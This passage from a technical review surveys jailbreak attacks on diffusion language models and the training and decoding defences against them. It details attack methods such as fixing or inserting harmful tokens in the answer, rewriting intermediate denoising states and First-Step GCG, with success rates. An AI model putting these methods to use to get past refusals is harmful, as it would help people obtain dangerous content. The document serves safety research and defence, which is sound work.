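$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[R-\beta\,D_{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

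where β is 0.05 and p_ref is the original model. The refusal can start anywhere in the window where it fits. The end-of-text token is there to stop the answer even if the opening has already complied. Training on 3,000 harmful questions from SORRY-Bench took about 12 minutes on two graphics processors.

For comparison, the researchers trained another model in the same way but applied the reward to the first tokens. The table gives attack success rates for LLaDA on HarmBench, scored with the researchers' own GPT-4.1 method.

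| Attack | Original | Trained at the start | MOSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avatar | 76.8% | 25.6% | 14.7% |
| TAP | 79.2% | 29.8% | 7.5% |
| Speakeasy | 70.5% | 24.5% | 14.5% |
| AOS | 64.1% | 31.4% | 6.1% |
| PAL | 73.8% | 29.2% | 5.4% |
| EPT | 77.9% | 32.7% | 3.6% |
| DIA | 68.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| AdvPrefix | 79.9% | 29.9% | 4.9% |

Changing the target from the start to the middle cut the average from about 30% to 8%. Results were similar with the StrongREJECT judge and on AdvBench. MOSA did worst against Avatar and Speakeasy, which disguise the purpose of the request. Xie and colleagues suspect the training data had too few disguised requests.

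On Dream, the average attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 64% to 6%. The starting rate is surprising, because other groups found that Dream resists most prompt attacks. TAP succeeded on 68.4% of requests here, while Jeung and colleagues measured 11.0% for PAIR, a related method, on the same benchmark. The comparison between the two kinds of training is more informative than the drop from the original model.

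MOSA may also work partly by making harmful answers short or incoherent. Xie and colleagues describe cases where the model starts to comply, produces the refusal partway through and then writes text that makes little sense. Their judge requires useful detail for a score above 3, so such an answer counts as safe even if it begins to help. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and code. These tests don't measure whether the model now refuses harmless questions more often.

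MOSA's success is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that models with ordinary training refuse mostly at the start of a response. Xie and colleagues asked a different question, which was where further training helps most. If a model already tends to refuse at the start, strengthening that tendency may help less than adding a second chance to refuse later.

Fixed text also links the two accounts. Words that a user puts in the middle of the answer are in place before the first denoising step, so the model has to fit its opening around them even though they come later in the text.

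### When the attacker can fix the middle directly

The supposed advantage for defenders holds only if attackers are limited to writing prompts, which is realistic for an ordinary chat service. Someone with a model's public weights, or an interface that offers infilling, can place words at token 30 without any search. Xie and colleagues did this in their position test, and DIJA places words throughout the answer.

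They did not run this test on the MOSA model, but they repeated the GCG search against it, and success at the thirtieth token stayed below 4%. They also redirected TAP, EPT and AdvPrefix towards the middle of the output, with success rates of 3.8% to 5.1%. These attacks try to make the model produce the words, which is much harder than fixing them in the output directly.

MOSA may not protect against attackers who fix text in the middle of the output or later. Fixed phrases spread through tokens 20 to 60 could leave no gap long enough for its refusal sentences. Text fixed after token 60 would leave room for a refusal but also make the model more likely to resume the harmful answer afterwards, as LLaDA did in the original test. But a model that has learned to end its answer in the middle might put end-of-text tokens in the gaps between fixed phrases.

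The closest evidence comes from other kinds of training. Jeung and colleagues gave LLaDA and Dream extra safety training, then tested two attacks, a prefill at the start and DIJA, on 160 HarmBench requests. "Refusal examples" means fine-tuning on complete refusals, and "preference training" means VRPO with safe answers preferred to harmful ones.

| Model and extra training | Prefill at the start | Scattered text (DIJA) |
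| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA, none | 69.6% | 82.9% |
| LLaDA, refusal examples | 65.8% | 79.6% |
| LLaDA, preference training | 9.0% | 45.0% |
| Dream, none | 64.0% | 84.4% |
| Dream, refusal examples | 34.4% | 85.4% |
| Dream, preference training | 12.7% | 68.1% |

Before preference training, scattered text was only moderately more effective than a prefill. On Dream, the training cut the prefill's success rate by four fifths but cut DIJA's by only one fifth. The two attacks use different words, so position alone doesn't explain the gap between their success rates. But each attack stayed the same before and after training, so the protection against prefills clearly carried over only partly to DIJA's scattered text.

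The order in which the model filled the blanks made little difference. Jeung and colleagues ran DIJA on the original models with five decoding orders, including right to left, and its success rate stayed between 76.9% and 87.5%. A defence that relies on the model writing its opening first would therefore not address the main cause of the attack's success.

In one extreme test, the user fixed an entire harmful answer except for one sentence. The attack succeeded on Dream more than 60% of the time, even after preference training. The success rate was zero for a version of Dream trained to fill such gaps with end-of-text tokens, so the judge's scores must have depended mainly on what the model put in the blank, not on the user's fixed text.

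## Inserting tokens part-way through denoising

In most of the experiments so far, the fixed words were in the answer before the first denoising step. Someone who controls the decoding software can also add words later, after the model has filled some positions. Researchers call this partly filled answer an intermediate state. In a masked model, it consists of the tokens kept so far and masks in all other positions.

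### Permanent and revisable tokens

In LLaDA's usual setting, a kept token never changes, which Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* calls a rigidity of masked diffusion. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) describes two ways to relax this rule. Remasking turns a kept token back into a mask for the model to fill again later, while revision overwrites the token directly. LLaDA2.1, a newer model in the family, already has a revision rule, and *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) proposes using remasking instead.

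DiffusionGemma goes further and samples a new token for every position in its 256-token block at each step. The sampler accepts positions in order of entropy, starting with the lowest, until the running total passes 0.1, and fills the rest with random vocabulary tokens. If five positions have entropies of 0.01, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.30, it accepts the first four and randomises the last. *One Block Ahead* (2026) points out that acceptance lasts for only one step. No token is permanent until the whole block is finished, after at most 48 steps.

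A word written into this block once is therefore part of the input for only one step, unless the model predicts it again. But the software also feeds the model's predictions from each step into the next, so the word can still have an effect after it is gone. This may be why words seeded at the first step in the hackathon project could still influence DiffusionGemma's answer after the model had overwritten them. An attacker who controls the sampler can also make the words permanent by writing them in again at every step.

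### How few tokens are enough

Yamabe and Sakuma (2025), in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, inserted harmful text into the output of three models that have permanent tokens. Their "anchoring attack" uses a complete harmful answer written by another model. At a chosen step t, the attack replaces the model's prediction with this answer, then masks tokens at random as usual. The model continues from the harmful tokens that remain unmasked. Answers were 128 tokens long and generated in 128 denoising steps, so about t harmful tokens remain at step t.

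For the answer "First take the wheel off, then lever the tyre over the rim", an insertion at step 1 might leave only "lever", and one at step 4 might leave "First", "wheel", "then" and "rim". The words that remain are determined by chance, so the results depend less on clever wording than the results of DIJA or PAD do.

The table gives average attack success rates over three runs on JailbreakBench. GPT-4o judged the responses, and a harm score of at least 3 out of 5 counted as a success.

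| Model | No insertion | Step 1 | Step 4 | Step 8 | Step 16 | Step 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA | 2.0% | 17.3% | 44.0% | 68.7% | 88.7% | 96.7% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 1.0% | 14.7% | 35.0% | 62.0% | 87.3% | 96.7% |
| MMaDA | 79.7% | 90.0% | 93.7% | 94.7% | 98.3% | 99.0% |

Inserting one token out of 128 raised LLaDA's rate from 2.0% to 17.3% (the paper's text gives 21%). Llama Guard 3 was somewhat stricter but showed the same pattern, with 15.0% at step 1 and 92.0% at step 32. The early steps are the best evidence about refusals, because by step 32 a quarter of the text being judged comes from the inserted answer. MMaDA complied with most requests even without inserted tokens.

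Yamabe and Sakuma conclude that later interventions are stronger, but their design doesn't separate an insertion's timing from its size. More harmful tokens remain at later steps, and every visible token in the new state comes from the harmful answer, so any refusal the model had begun is gone. Wang and colleagues, who added a single refusal word and left the rest of the text unchanged, found that later insertions had less effect. A cleaner test would insert the same few harmful tokens at different steps of an otherwise ordinary run.

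The kind of word inserted also matters. In another experiment, the researchers put one word in the middle of LLaDA's masked answer to a harmful request and added up the probabilities of common refusal phrases. Words that imply a sequence, such as "finally", reduced this total the most. Words for weapons had no consistent effect, probably because refusals often name the thing they refuse to discuss. Some unrelated words, such as "mountain", also reduced it. This fits the earlier Bayes calculation. But the experiment used only one request, and making a refusal less likely doesn't necessarily make a harmful answer more likely, since after "mountain" the model may write something irrelevant.

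### When the attacker can only write the prompt

Ordinary chat users cannot access the intermediate states of denoising. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks, treats control over decoding as a separate kind of access, not directly comparable with the usual access categories for left-to-right models.

Yamabe and Sakuma therefore also tested an attacker who can change only the prompt. They used the GCG string search with a chosen harmful answer as its target. For a diffusion model, the probability of that answer depends on every order in which the software might reveal the tokens. Estimating it from random samples is slow and imprecise, so their version, First-Step GCG, instead maximises the probability the model gives the whole answer at the first step, when all its positions are masked.

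To justify this, they offer a lower bound on the probability of ending up with the answer r to a request q after T steps:

$$\log p(r\mid q)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{T}\log \pi_\theta(r\mid q,\text{all masked})$$

Here π is the model's prediction in a single step. The division by T appears to be a mistake. Suppose an answer has two words, each independently "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the model takes two steps. The first-step probability of "yes yes" is 1/4, so the formula gives a final probability of at least 1/2, but the actual probability is 1/4. Without the division, the bound holds as long as filling in some of the answer's tokens never makes the others less likely. The mistake doesn't affect the attack, because dividing by a constant doesn't change which string scores highest.

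| Attack on JailbreakBench | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | MMaDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.0% | 1.0% | 79.7% |
| GCG with random samples | 20.0% | 12.5% | 85.3% |
| First-Step GCG | 58.0% | 49.5% | 92.7% |

First-Step GCG was also about 20 times faster. In the earlier GCG tests, LLaDA-1.5 looked much more resistant than a left-to-right Llama model. With a better search method, attacks succeed about as often on LLaDA-1.5 as on Llama, so much of its apparent resistance probably came from a weak attack. The search still requires the model's weights, so the attacker needs more access than a user of a closed service has.

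### Recovery Alignment

Yamabe and Sakuma add the partly harmful answers that ordinary refusal training leaves out, with a method called Recovery Alignment:

1. The software takes a question and a harmful answer from the BeaverTails dataset and masks all but about t of the answer's tokens.
2. The model completes the answer from this contaminated state.
3. An existing reward model scores the finished answer for safety and usefulness.
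4. Reinforcement learning compares several answers and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

If r is the harmful answer, m_t the random masking, r_T the finished answer and R the reward, the objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(q,r_T)\big],\qquad r_t\sim m_t(\cdot\mid r),\quad r_T\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid q,r_t)$$

The harmful tokens are permanent, so the model has to write a safe answer around them. For example, if "tube" remains from an answer about repairs, the model could write "I can't help with tube repairs."

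The number of surviving tokens rises steadily over the S training steps. At training step s it is

$$t=\left\lfloor t_{\min}+\frac{s}{S}\,(t_{\max}-t_{\min})\right\rfloor$$

With a range of 0 to 32, for example, the model would face 16 harmful tokens halfway through training. Choosing the number of harmful tokens, t, at random worked less well, and keeping it at the maximum throughout gave inadequate protection. When the maximum was too high, the model learned to earn rewards with meaningless text. Training on harmful pairs alone made the model refuse too much, so the researchers also included the harmless pairs in BeaverTails. Training took about 16 hours on four graphics processors.

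The table compares the method with others on LLaDA, again using JailbreakBench with GPT-4o as the judge. "Rewards only" refers to the same training, but starting from fully masked answers.

| Attack | Original | DPO | MOSA | Rewards only | Recovery Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring, step 1 | 17.3% | 10.0% | 6.0% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| Anchoring, step 8 | 68.7% | 51.7% | 46.0% | 49.0% | 3.0% |
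| Anchoring, step 16 | 88.7% | 81.7% | 79.7% | 76.7% | 8.3% |
| Anchoring, step 32 | 96.7% | 95.3% | 94.7% | 92.3% | 50.7% |
| PAD | 67.3% | 35.3% | 32.3% | 40.7% | 1.0% |
| DIJA | 92.0% | 88.0% | 86.7% | 82.3% | 35.7% |
| First-Step GCG | 58.0% | 46.3% | 28.0% | 25.0% | 11.3% |

Comparison with "rewards only" shows that most of the protection against inserted text comes from the contaminated states. The anchoring rows are the easiest test because the attack inserts tokens in the same way as the training did. DIJA uses a different pattern and still succeeds on more than a third of requests. In the MOSA column, training the middle of the answer halves PAD's success rate but barely affects DIJA's, at least in this reimplementation on other data. This result helps answer a question that Xie and colleagues left open.

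Results for LLaDA-1.5 were similar. MMaDA improved less. After Recovery Alignment, DIJA still succeeded on 70.0% of requests, and anchoring at step 32 succeeded on 79.3%.

Recovery Alignment also helps against ordinary jailbreaks, which insert no tokens. Crescendo, one such jailbreak in the table below, builds up to the harmful request over several turns of conversation.

| Attack on LLaDA | Original | Rewards only | Recovery Alignment |
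| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR | 44.3% | 26.3% | 10.0% |
| Crescendo | 81.3% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 92.7% | 75.7% | 72.3% |

The researchers suggest that any harmful answer, whatever caused it, passes through partly harmful states, so a model trained on such states has more chances to turn away from the harmful answer. Training on these contaminated states added little protection against ReNeLLM, which disguises the request, perhaps because the model doesn't recognise the half-finished answer as harmful either. The PAIR figures depend heavily on the judge. With Llama Guard 3 as the judge, only 5.0% of attacks on the original model were classed as successful. PAIR's rewriting often makes the request itself less harmful.

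LLaDA's average score on eleven general benchmarks barely changed, from 52.2% to 52.6%, but some individual scores rose and others fell. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose from 47.6% to 53.4%, while the coding test HumanEval fell from 22.0% to 17.1%. None of the eleven measures how often the model refuses harmless requests.

### Depth in left-to-right and diffusion models

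In Qi and colleagues' recovery training for left-to-right models, the only measure of depth is the number of harmful tokens before the refusal. The closest equivalent in a diffusion model is the number of harmful tokens already in place, but their share of the answer seems to matter more. Yamabe and Sakuma varied the answer length from 32 to 512 tokens and found that fewer inserted tokens were enough to defeat the retrained models when the answer was short.

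Two states with the same number of harmful tokens can also differ greatly. For one harmful answer of 128 tokens, a left-to-right model can be given only 129 partial versions, including the empty and the complete one. A diffusion model can be given any subset of the tokens, so there are 2¹²⁸ versions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, of which 10,668,000 have exactly four visible tokens. Recovery Alignment used 2,500 training steps with eight examples each, so it trained the model on about 20,000 contaminated states across all questions, and the model had to generalise to the rest.

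Scattered tokens also break up the space for a refusal. After a harmful opening, a left-to-right model can still write a complete sentence. In a diffusion model, 32 scattered tokens leave 96 free positions in as many as 33 gaps, or about three tokens per gap. This probably explains why Recovery Alignment does much worse at step 32 than at step 16. Scattered tokens also make supervised training harder. Qi and colleagues could attach an ordinary refusal to any harmful opening, but with scattered tokens developers would need a safe answer that fits around each set of fixed words. A reward model avoids this problem because it only has to score what the diffusion model writes.

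### What inserted tokens show about self-correction

He and colleagues argue that each denoising step shrinks the chance of an unsafe answer by some factor, which can be roughly estimated from the anchoring results. After an insertion at step 16, LLaDA has 112 steps left. If each step cut the chance of harm by just 1%, even a 100% chance would fall to 32% by the end. The measured rate was 88.7%, which implies an average reduction of at most about 0.1% per step, so LLaDA hardly corrects itself with that many harmful tokens in place.

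With fewer inserted tokens, LLaDA seems to recover and refuse some requests. Four tokens cut the immediate probability of a refusal phrase almost to zero, yet LLaDA gave harmful answers to only 44.0% of requests. About 69% of its finished answers contained at least one phrase from the researchers' refusal list. That list includes common expressions such as "However" and "In fact", so not all of these answers were refusals, but the probability of a refusal phrase at one step evidently doesn't determine whether the finished answer is a refusal.

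*Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* tracked individual positions in LLaDA's answers. A position counted as risky if its hidden state pointed strongly in a harmful direction when its token became permanent. The hidden state can still change after that as the surrounding text fills in. The table shows the share of risky positions that were still risky later.

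| Outcome of the jailbreak | After 32 more steps | After 96 more steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful | 80% | 72% |
| Failed | 64% | 60% |

Most of the harmful signal therefore remains even when the attack fails. The model then seems to reach a safe answer mainly through what it writes in the other positions, which it can do only if the attacker has left enough of them free.

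## Training diffusion models to refuse from any partial answer

Recovery Alignment trains a model to write a safe answer around whatever words an attacker has fixed, which is hard when scattered words leave only two or three free positions in a row. Jeung and colleagues published a different method, A2D (Any-Order, Any-Step Defense), in September 2025 and presented it at ICLR in 2026. A2D trains the model to put an end-of-text token in every blank of a harmful answer, which it can do however short the gap is.

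### How A2D works

Ordinary refusal training masks part of a refusal and teaches the model to restore it. A2D also masks harmful answers, but gives the model something else to predict there. One training step goes like this:

1. Draw a request and an answer from either a harmful set or a set of safe answers.
2. Draw a mask rate at random, between a small minimum and 1, and mask each token of the answer with that probability.
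3. If the answer is harmful, make the end-of-text token the target for every masked position. If it is safe, use the original tokens as targets.
4. Run the model once, compare its predictions at the masked positions with the targets, and adjust the weights.

If y is the answer, the target at a masked position j is therefore

$$y_j^{*}=\begin{cases}\text{end-of-text} & \text{if the answer is harmful}\\ y_j & \text{if the answer is safe}\end{cases}$$

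For the model that refuses questions about bicycle repair, the training data might look like this:

| Kind of answer | Masked answer | Targets for the blanks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | First take ___ wheel off, then ___ the tyre over the ___. | end-of-text, end-of-text, end-of-text |
| Safe (a refusal) | I ___ help with bicycle ___. | can't, repairs |
| Safe (another topic) | Knead the ___ and let it ___. | dough, rise |

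In the first row, the visible words come from a compliant answer and the model should still decline. Ordinary refusal training leaves this case out. The row's first blank hides only the word "the", and A2D gives it the same target as every other masked token in a harmful answer. Jeung and colleagues describe A2D as suppressing harmful spans, but the procedure doesn't pick out dangerous words. The model has to use the request and the visible words to decide whether to refuse.

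In an appendix, Jeung and colleagues describe the trained model as a text generator with a built-in harm classifier. Let c be everything the model can see, q(c) its estimate that this context is harmful, and p_gen its ordinary predictions. Then, for any token v other than end-of-text,

$$p(\text{end-of-text}\mid c)\approx q(c),\qquad p(v\mid c)\approx (1-q(c))\,p_{\text{gen}}(v\mid c)$$

If "lever" would normally have a probability of 60% at some blank and q(c) is 95%, its probability falls to 3% and the end-of-text token gets 95%. In the earlier Bayes calculation, fixed words favoured compliance because they were typical of compliant answers. After A2D training, the same words can also count as evidence of harm, so fixing more of them may make the model stop. Neutral connecting words like those in PAD carry no such evidence, so the estimate has to come mainly from the request.

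The training data came from BeaverTails. The main text gives 30,000 examples, but the appendix lists 3,021 (1,733 harmful and 1,288 safe). Training went through them ten times, so the larger figure probably counts repeats. The researchers applied A2D to LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream after the models' original safety training, and adjusted only a small set of added weights.

The mix of data also affects what the model does when the whole answer is masked and it can see only the request. Training on harmful pairs pushes it to predict end-of-text at every position, while training on safe pairs pushes it to write a safe reply. Harmful pairs make up 57% of the data, and a larger share of the pairs with harmful-looking requests, because some safe pairs have harmless requests. End-of-text is therefore likely to be the top prediction at every position, so the model may often give an empty answer even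 when nobody has fixed any text.

### Results against fixed text

Jeung and colleagues compared A2D with the two kinds of extra training described earlier, refusal examples and preference training. These are the attack success rates on HarmBench:

| Model and training | Plain request | PAIR | ReNeLLM | Prefill | DIJA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA, refusal examples | 5.0% | 66.3% | 41.9% | 65.0% | 80.0% |
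| LLaDA, preference training | 2.5% | 31.9% | 18.8% | 8.8% | 46.3% |
| LLaDA, A2D | 2.5% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| LLaDA-1.5, refusal examples | 6.9% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 65.6% | 81.3% |
| LLaDA-1.5, preference training | 11.3% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 58.1% | 73.1% |
| LLaDA-1.5, A2D | 5.0% | 11.3% | 21.3% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Dream, refusal examples | 0.0% | 33.1% | 29.4% | 33.8% | 85.6% |
| Dream, preference training | 0.0% | 4.4% | 28.1% | 12.5% | 69.4% |
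| Dream, A2D | 0.0% | 4.4% | 9.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The averages over three runs in the earlier comparison of prefills and DIJA differ from these figures by at most 1.3 percentage points.

A2D kept the success rates of both attacks that fix output tokens below 4% on all three models, although its training included no DIJA templates. Its lead over preference training is smaller against attacks that work through the prompt. On LLaDA, the two methods perform almost equally against ReNeLLM, which disguises the request. This makes sense if the model acts as a harm classifier, because the disguise hides the evidence of harm.

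On StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench and AdvBench, DIJA succeeded on 77.3% to 92.3% of requests to the original models and on at most 1.3% after A2D. Preference training cut DIJA's success on LLaDA to 22.5% on JailbreakBench and 11.3% on AdvBench. It did better on both than on HarmBench, so the size of A2D's advantage over it depends on the requests.

To find out whether the choice of token matters, the researchers repeated the training on LLaDA with other targets for the blanks:

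| Target token | DIJA success | PAIR success | MMLU (general knowledge) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End-of-text | 1.3% | 12.5% | 63.2% |
| A reserved token the model had never seen | 3.1% | 13.8% | 60.5% |
| "the" | 3.1% | 15.0% | 55.7% |
| "claim" | 1.9% | 13.8% | 55.3% |

Training a model to fill the blanks in masked harmful answers with "the" protects against DIJA nearly as well as training it to fill them with end-of-text tokens, so most of the protection must come from training on these answers rather than from the choice of token. That choice matters more for the model's usefulness. Jeung and colleagues think end-of-text reduces usefulness least because models already produce long runs of it as padding after a finished answer.

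The principle also applies to left-to-right models. In a small trial, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B harmful openings and trained them to predict end-of-text as the next token. This is a version of Qi and colleagues' recovery training in which the refusal is a single token. Before training, prefills succeeded on 47.5% of requests to Qwen and 46.3% of requests to Llama. Both rates fell to zero. PAIR's success rate barely changed on Qwen (from 11.9% to 11.3%) but fell from 42.5% to 29.4% on Llama.

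### Decoding orders and a single missing sentence

A2D's protection against DIJA doesn't depend on the order in which the model fills the blanks. Across the five decoding orders that Jeung and colleagues tested, DIJA's success rate was at most 1.3% on LLaDA, 3.8% on LLaDA-1.5 and zero on Dream.

Writing order mattered more for attacks through the prompt. PAIR succeeded on 22.5% of requests to the A2D version of LLaDA when the model wrote from left to right, but on 8.8% when it wrote from right to left. Low rates in right-to-left order can be misleading, however, because an empty answer counts as safe even if the model is failing to write. In that order, PAIR succeeded on 0.6% of requests to Dream with no added training, and ReNeLLM on none, because the model mostly produced end-of-text tokens.

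The most pressure from fixed text comes in the test mentioned earlier, where only one sentence of a harmful answer is missing. A harmless version would be a complete bread recipe with only the third step blank:

"1. Knead the dough. 2. Let it rise for an hour. 3. ______ 4. Bake until brown."

A2D cut the attack's success rate to nearly zero on LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream. The attacker in this test already has most of the harmful answer, so the test is a poor measure of how much a real attacker would gain.

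It does show that the training generalises to new patterns of blanks. A2D masks each token independently, so training examples almost never have one whole sentence missing and the rest intact. For a 100-token answer with a given 20-token gap, the chance of masking exactly those 20 tokens is less than 1 in 10²¹, even at the most favourable mask rate.

Jeung and colleagues also repeated their divergence measurement and found that the A2D model differed greatly from the base model throughout the answer. The prompts for this measurement came from BeaverTails, which was also the source of the training data, so the attack results are better evidence that the effect extends to new requests.

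### Usefulness, over-refusal and an early alarm

A2D appears to do little harm to a model's ordinary performance. Across the models, its average scores for general knowledge, mathematics and coding ranged from 1.6 percentage points below those of preference training to 2.8 points above. Training on refusal examples did more harm. On GSM8K, Dream scored 63.0% after that training and 81.8% after A2D.

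The A2D models also refused none of the safe questions in XSTest, while refusal examples and preference training both increased over-refusal. The safe answers in the training data probably help, since some of them reply to requests that only look harmful. But the model writes the whole answer in these tests, so they don't measure how often it leaves a blank empty in a harmless document about a sensitive subject, such as a safety leaflet or a medical form.

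The end-of-text probability can also signal a harmful request. After the first denoising step, the software checks this probability at the leftmost masked position and, if it is above a chosen threshold, stops and returns nothing. A refusal then needs only one run of the model, and Jeung and colleagues report a speedup of up to 19.3 times on harmful requests.

When the researchers raised the threshold, the alarm stopped fewer safe XSTest questions but also saved less time on harmful requests. The perfect XSTest result therefore doesn't apply to a model with a sensitive alarm.

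An attacker might also instruct the model not to stop. Jeung and colleagues added instructions to ReNeLLM that asked for the longest possible answer or told the model not to produce the end-of-text token. The attack's success rate fell in every case, from 17.5% to 13.1% and 12.5% on LLaDA, and from 9.4% to 3.8% and 1.9% on Dream. They conclude that the refusal doesn't depend on the score of a single token. The test is weak evidence for that, because an instruction in the prompt doesn't change the decoding software. Software that restricts the allowed tokens, as output grammars do, can exclude any token, including the end-of-text token.

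### A worded refusal as the target

Wen and colleagues, who developed the DIJA attack, also tried their own defence on LLaDA, in which the model still refuses in words. They took about 10,000 harmful instructions, half from the WildGuard dataset and half from the one used for Circuit Breakers, and used DIJA to produce partly written answers. They paired each answer with a standard refusal, masked the refusal, and trained the model to restore it while the rest of the text stayed fixed.

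The table shows DIJA's results before and after this training, with the same judges as in the researchers' main tests.

| Measure | Original LLaDA | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench, attack success | 55.5% | 32.5% |
| JailbreakBench, attack success | 81.0% | 25.0% |
| StrongREJECT score (0 to 100) | 60.8 | 29.4 |

Despite the large improvement, DIJA still succeeds on HarmBench almost twice as often as plain requests did against the original model (17.7%). A2D reduced DIJA's success rate to 1.3% without training on the attack's templates, but the two groups measured different starting rates for DIJA, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

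The placement of the refusal may explain some of what remains. According to one part of the paper, the refusal replaces the harmful text in the blanks, but according to the training details, it is added after the partly written answer. If it comes at the end, training doesn't directly teach the model what to put in the blanks before it.

The training also lowered the model's scores from 32.4% to 27.5% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and from 51.5% to 47.8% on the reasoning test BBH, while its GSM8K score hardly changed. Wen and colleagues expected some loss of ability because they had not mixed in any ordinary training data.

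That omission could cause a bigger problem for infilling. Every partly written answer in the training set came with a refusal, so the model may have learned to refuse any text with blanks, including a half-finished recipe. The general benchmarks would not reveal this. A2D's training guards against it by masking safe answers in the same way as harmful ones, so that blanks alone don't indicate harm.

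### Later attacks on A2D

Two later groups retrained models with A2D and found much weaker protection. DIJA succeeded 26% of the time on JailbreakBench against the version of Dream that Ma and colleagues trained, compared with zero in the original tests. Ma and colleagues had tuned that version for usefulness, so A2D's protection seems to depend considerably on its training settings. The tests also used different judges, which may account for some of the gap.

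In *Re-Mask and Redirect*, Singh (2026) reports an attack that rewrites a model's intermediate states. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded on 89.9% of 159 HarmBench requests to LLaDA retrained with A2D, compared with 76.1% for the undefended model. A 14-point gap is unlikely to be chance with this many requests, but it comes from a single retrained model.

Singh's explanation is that a worded refusal, unlike a silent stop, puts words in the answer that give some protection. Each of these words that the attacker leaves visible makes further refusal more likely.

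The test in which Wang and colleagues fixed a refusal in the base model's answers supports part of this account, because the sentence still helped when it stood in the middle:

| Position of the refusal | Harmful answers from LLaDA's base model |
| --- | --- |
| None | 86.3% |
| Token 1 | 7.7% |
| Token 16 | 16.6% |
| Token 32 | 35.1% |
| Token 64 | 35.5% |

The protection is far from complete. In Singh's test, the undefended LLaDA normally refused in words, but attacks still succeeded against it 76.1% of the time.

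It is also unclear why the A2D model did so badly, since its training covers partly harmful answers and it resisted ordinary prefills almost completely in the original tests. Singh used the official code and settings, but a small difference in training could still have affected the result. Testing the same retrained model against plain prefills and DIJA would show whether it had the usual protection. Researchers could test the proposed explanation by training two models on the same masked harmful answers, one to stop silently and one to refuse in words, and giving both the same attack.

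The attack's success on undefended LLaDA also varied by subject, from 42.1% of chemical and biological requests to at least 75% in every other category. Singh suggests that developers had included more safety training on chemical and biological topics, and that such training can remain partly effective under the attack.

An attacker needs control over the decoding software to rewrite intermediate states. Someone who runs an open model has that control, but could also download the original LLaDA and avoid A2D. The result therefore matters most for a service that keeps its weights private and lets users change unfinished answers. Jeung and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to either result.

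### What a silent stop costs the user

When a model refuses in words, the user knows that it has declined. The model can also give a reason, which lets someone with a legitimate purpose rephrase the request, and suggest a safer source of help. If the model just stops, the user may not know whether it refused, reached a length limit or failed.

The refusal can look like agreement. In an example from Jeung and colleagues, the A2D model repeats an opening that the prompt demanded and then produces only end-of-text tokens. The bicycle model's whole answer might be "Sure, here's how to mend a puncture." A user would probably think this was a fault and try again.

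Stopping silently is riskier in infilling, because the text around the blank remains. If the model wrongly left out the third step of the bread recipe, the reader would see kneading, rising and baking, and might not notice the gap. A program that fills in forms could store an empty field as if the source document had no information for it. Harmful text that was fixed in place also stays in the finished answer, since A2D controls only what the model adds.

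These drawbacks mostly affect people whose requests the model wrongly refuses. XSTest results suggest that such refusals are rare for A2D, but researchers need to count them carefully, because a search for stock apologies would count an empty answer as a successful reply.

A stop triggered by the early alarm is easy to recognise, so the software around the model could supply the missing explanation by showing a standard message. Later stops are more ambiguous because the same token also marks an ordinary ending. An end-of-text token in the middle of a document is suspicious, but it could also mean that the user left a longer blank than the text needed.

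A reserved token used only for refusals would remove the ambiguity. In the test of different target tokens, DIJA succeeded on 3.1% of requests with this option, and the MMLU score was 2.7 points lower than with end-of-text. The service could then replace the token with an explanation for the user. That would not answer Singh's objection, though, because the explanation would be added only after the model had filled the blanks. MOSA's refusals put words in the answer during generation, before the end-of-text token, but they need a gap long enough to hold a sentence.

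## Decoding rules, filters and limits on access

Providers can also change the software around a model without changing its weights. The software can fill the blanks differently, check the text for harm, or stop users from fixing tokens at all. RAEC, a decoding rule, takes the first approach by making early signs of refusal permanent.

A decoding rule that must keep fixed tokens can change only the blanks, and the words around the blanks still make a harmful answer more likely. Letting the rule overwrite fixed tokens would remove that restriction, but users could no longer rely on their own text being kept, which defeats the purpose of infilling.

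### Redoing the blanks

Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, describe a defence for diffusion models that keeps the fixed tokens. It has two parts. One adds randomness to the choice of which predictions to keep, since always keeping the most confident ones can discard an uncertain "sorry". If cᵢ is the model's confidence at position i and Rᵢ a random number between 0 and 1, the software keeps the positions with the highest values of

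$$(1-\alpha_n)\,c_i+\alpha_n R_i,\qquad \alpha_n=\alpha_0\left(1-\frac{n-1}{N-1}\right)$$

at step n of N. The randomness is strongest at the first step and fades to nothing by the last. Suppose the model predicts "First" with confidence 0.9 at one position and "sorry" with 0.6 at another, and the software keeps only one of them. At the first step, "sorry" wins about 4.5% of the time with the setting for LLaDA (α₀ = 0.3) and 38% with the one for Dream (0.7).

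The other part is an audit followed by a repair. The software runs the request through the model without the fixed text and averages the hidden states, which gives a vector h_req. It does the same for the complete input, which gives h_in, and calculates the "safety divergence":

$$SD=1-\frac{h_{req}\cdot h_{in}}{\lVert h_{req}\rVert\,\lVert h_{in}\rVert}$$

The result is zero if the two vectors point in the same direction. If the result reaches 0.1, the software masks 90% of the tokens the model wrote in the first block and refills them in eight extra steps. At each of these positions, it bans the token that was there before.

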